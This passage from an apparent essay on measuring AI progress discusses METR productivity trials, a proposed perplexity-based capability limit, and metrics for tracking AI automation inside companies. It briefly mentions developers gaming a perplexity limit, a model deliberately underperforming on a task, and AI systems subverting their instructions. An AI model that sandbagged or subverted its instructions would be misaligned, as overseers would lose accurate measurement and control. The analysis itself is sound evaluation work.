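A randomised experiment would be better evidence, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it no longer trusted the data. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably made the tools look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time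 people who ran several agents at once.

The fine-tuning pilot that METR published on 30 November avoids the first problem because every participant gets an AI model, either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The models are assigned at random, so neither hiring nor extra training compute can explain the speedup factor of 1.8. This makes it better evidence of causation than any trend line.

The pilot result still covers only one script, and it compares Fable 5 with another AI model, not with unaided work. The similarity between the factor of 1.8 here and the 1.9 on AECI is not enough for the first to support the second. On Cotra's assumptions, multiplying labour by 1.8 speeds up software progress by a factor of √1.8, or about 1.34, and overall progress by about 1.17. The pilot is mainly useful as a method that METR could repeat on other tasks and with newer models.

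### A limit on perplexity

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. An agreement to slow down would need a measure that rival companies accept. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to measure capability.

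Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It involves only one task, so it needs no exchange rate between tasks, and a company can measure it cheaply and precisely. The companies would have to agree on the texts and correct for differences between tokenizers, but they could do both.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and the index would stay flat while the models improved.

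Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Companies usually want a high score, but under a limit they would want their models to look weak. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, which is a perplexity of 1.25. If its developer flattens these to 0.6 and 0.4, the perplexity rises to 1.67, but the model still ranks the same token first. A suite of tasks would be harder to manipulate this way, though a model could also deliberately underperform on one.

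Choosing the cut score would be difficult even with honestly reported figures. Nobody has shown which perplexity corresponds to which danger, so people would have to set the first cut score by judgement, much as an Angoff panel does.

### Screening, trend breaks and ruling out

An index is well suited to screening, where an evaluator decides only whether to look more closely at a model. With a standard error of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, an evaluator could fully investigate every model that scores above 0.8. This would miss a model whose true value is 1 only about 2% of the time, and a false alarm would mean some extra work. Small errors in the weights matter less here because the cutoff is 0.2 below the threshold.

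An index can also reveal a break in a trend, provided the break still appears under reasonable changes to the scale and the choice of models. AECI gave METR a reason to ask what had changed at Anthropic. Attributing most of the change to AI required interviews and internal data, because a company that had automated its research could have the same slope as one that had doubled its staff.

Using a low score to rule out a danger requires stricter test conditions. The developer must give the model a good scaffold and a large budget, the tasks must cover skills that the danger requires, and the suite must be hard enough to measure capabilities above the model's. METR's 38 hard tasks did not meet the last condition for Mythos 5, because they could not set an upper bound for it. When the conditions hold, failure is informative. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of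 no, based on InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether AI can automate AI research. That answer concerns full automation, so AI could already be doubling the pace of progress.

Chan and colleagues propose directly measuring the effects of automation inside a company. Their 14 metrics include how researchers divide their time, how many researchers the company employs, how it distributes its computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Others concern control, such as how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

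They do not recommend averaging these metrics. A rise in AI's use for high-stakes decisions might be harmless if defects were falling, but it would be a serious concern if defects were rising too. An average could hide that combination, because a company could offset it with a good score on another metric.
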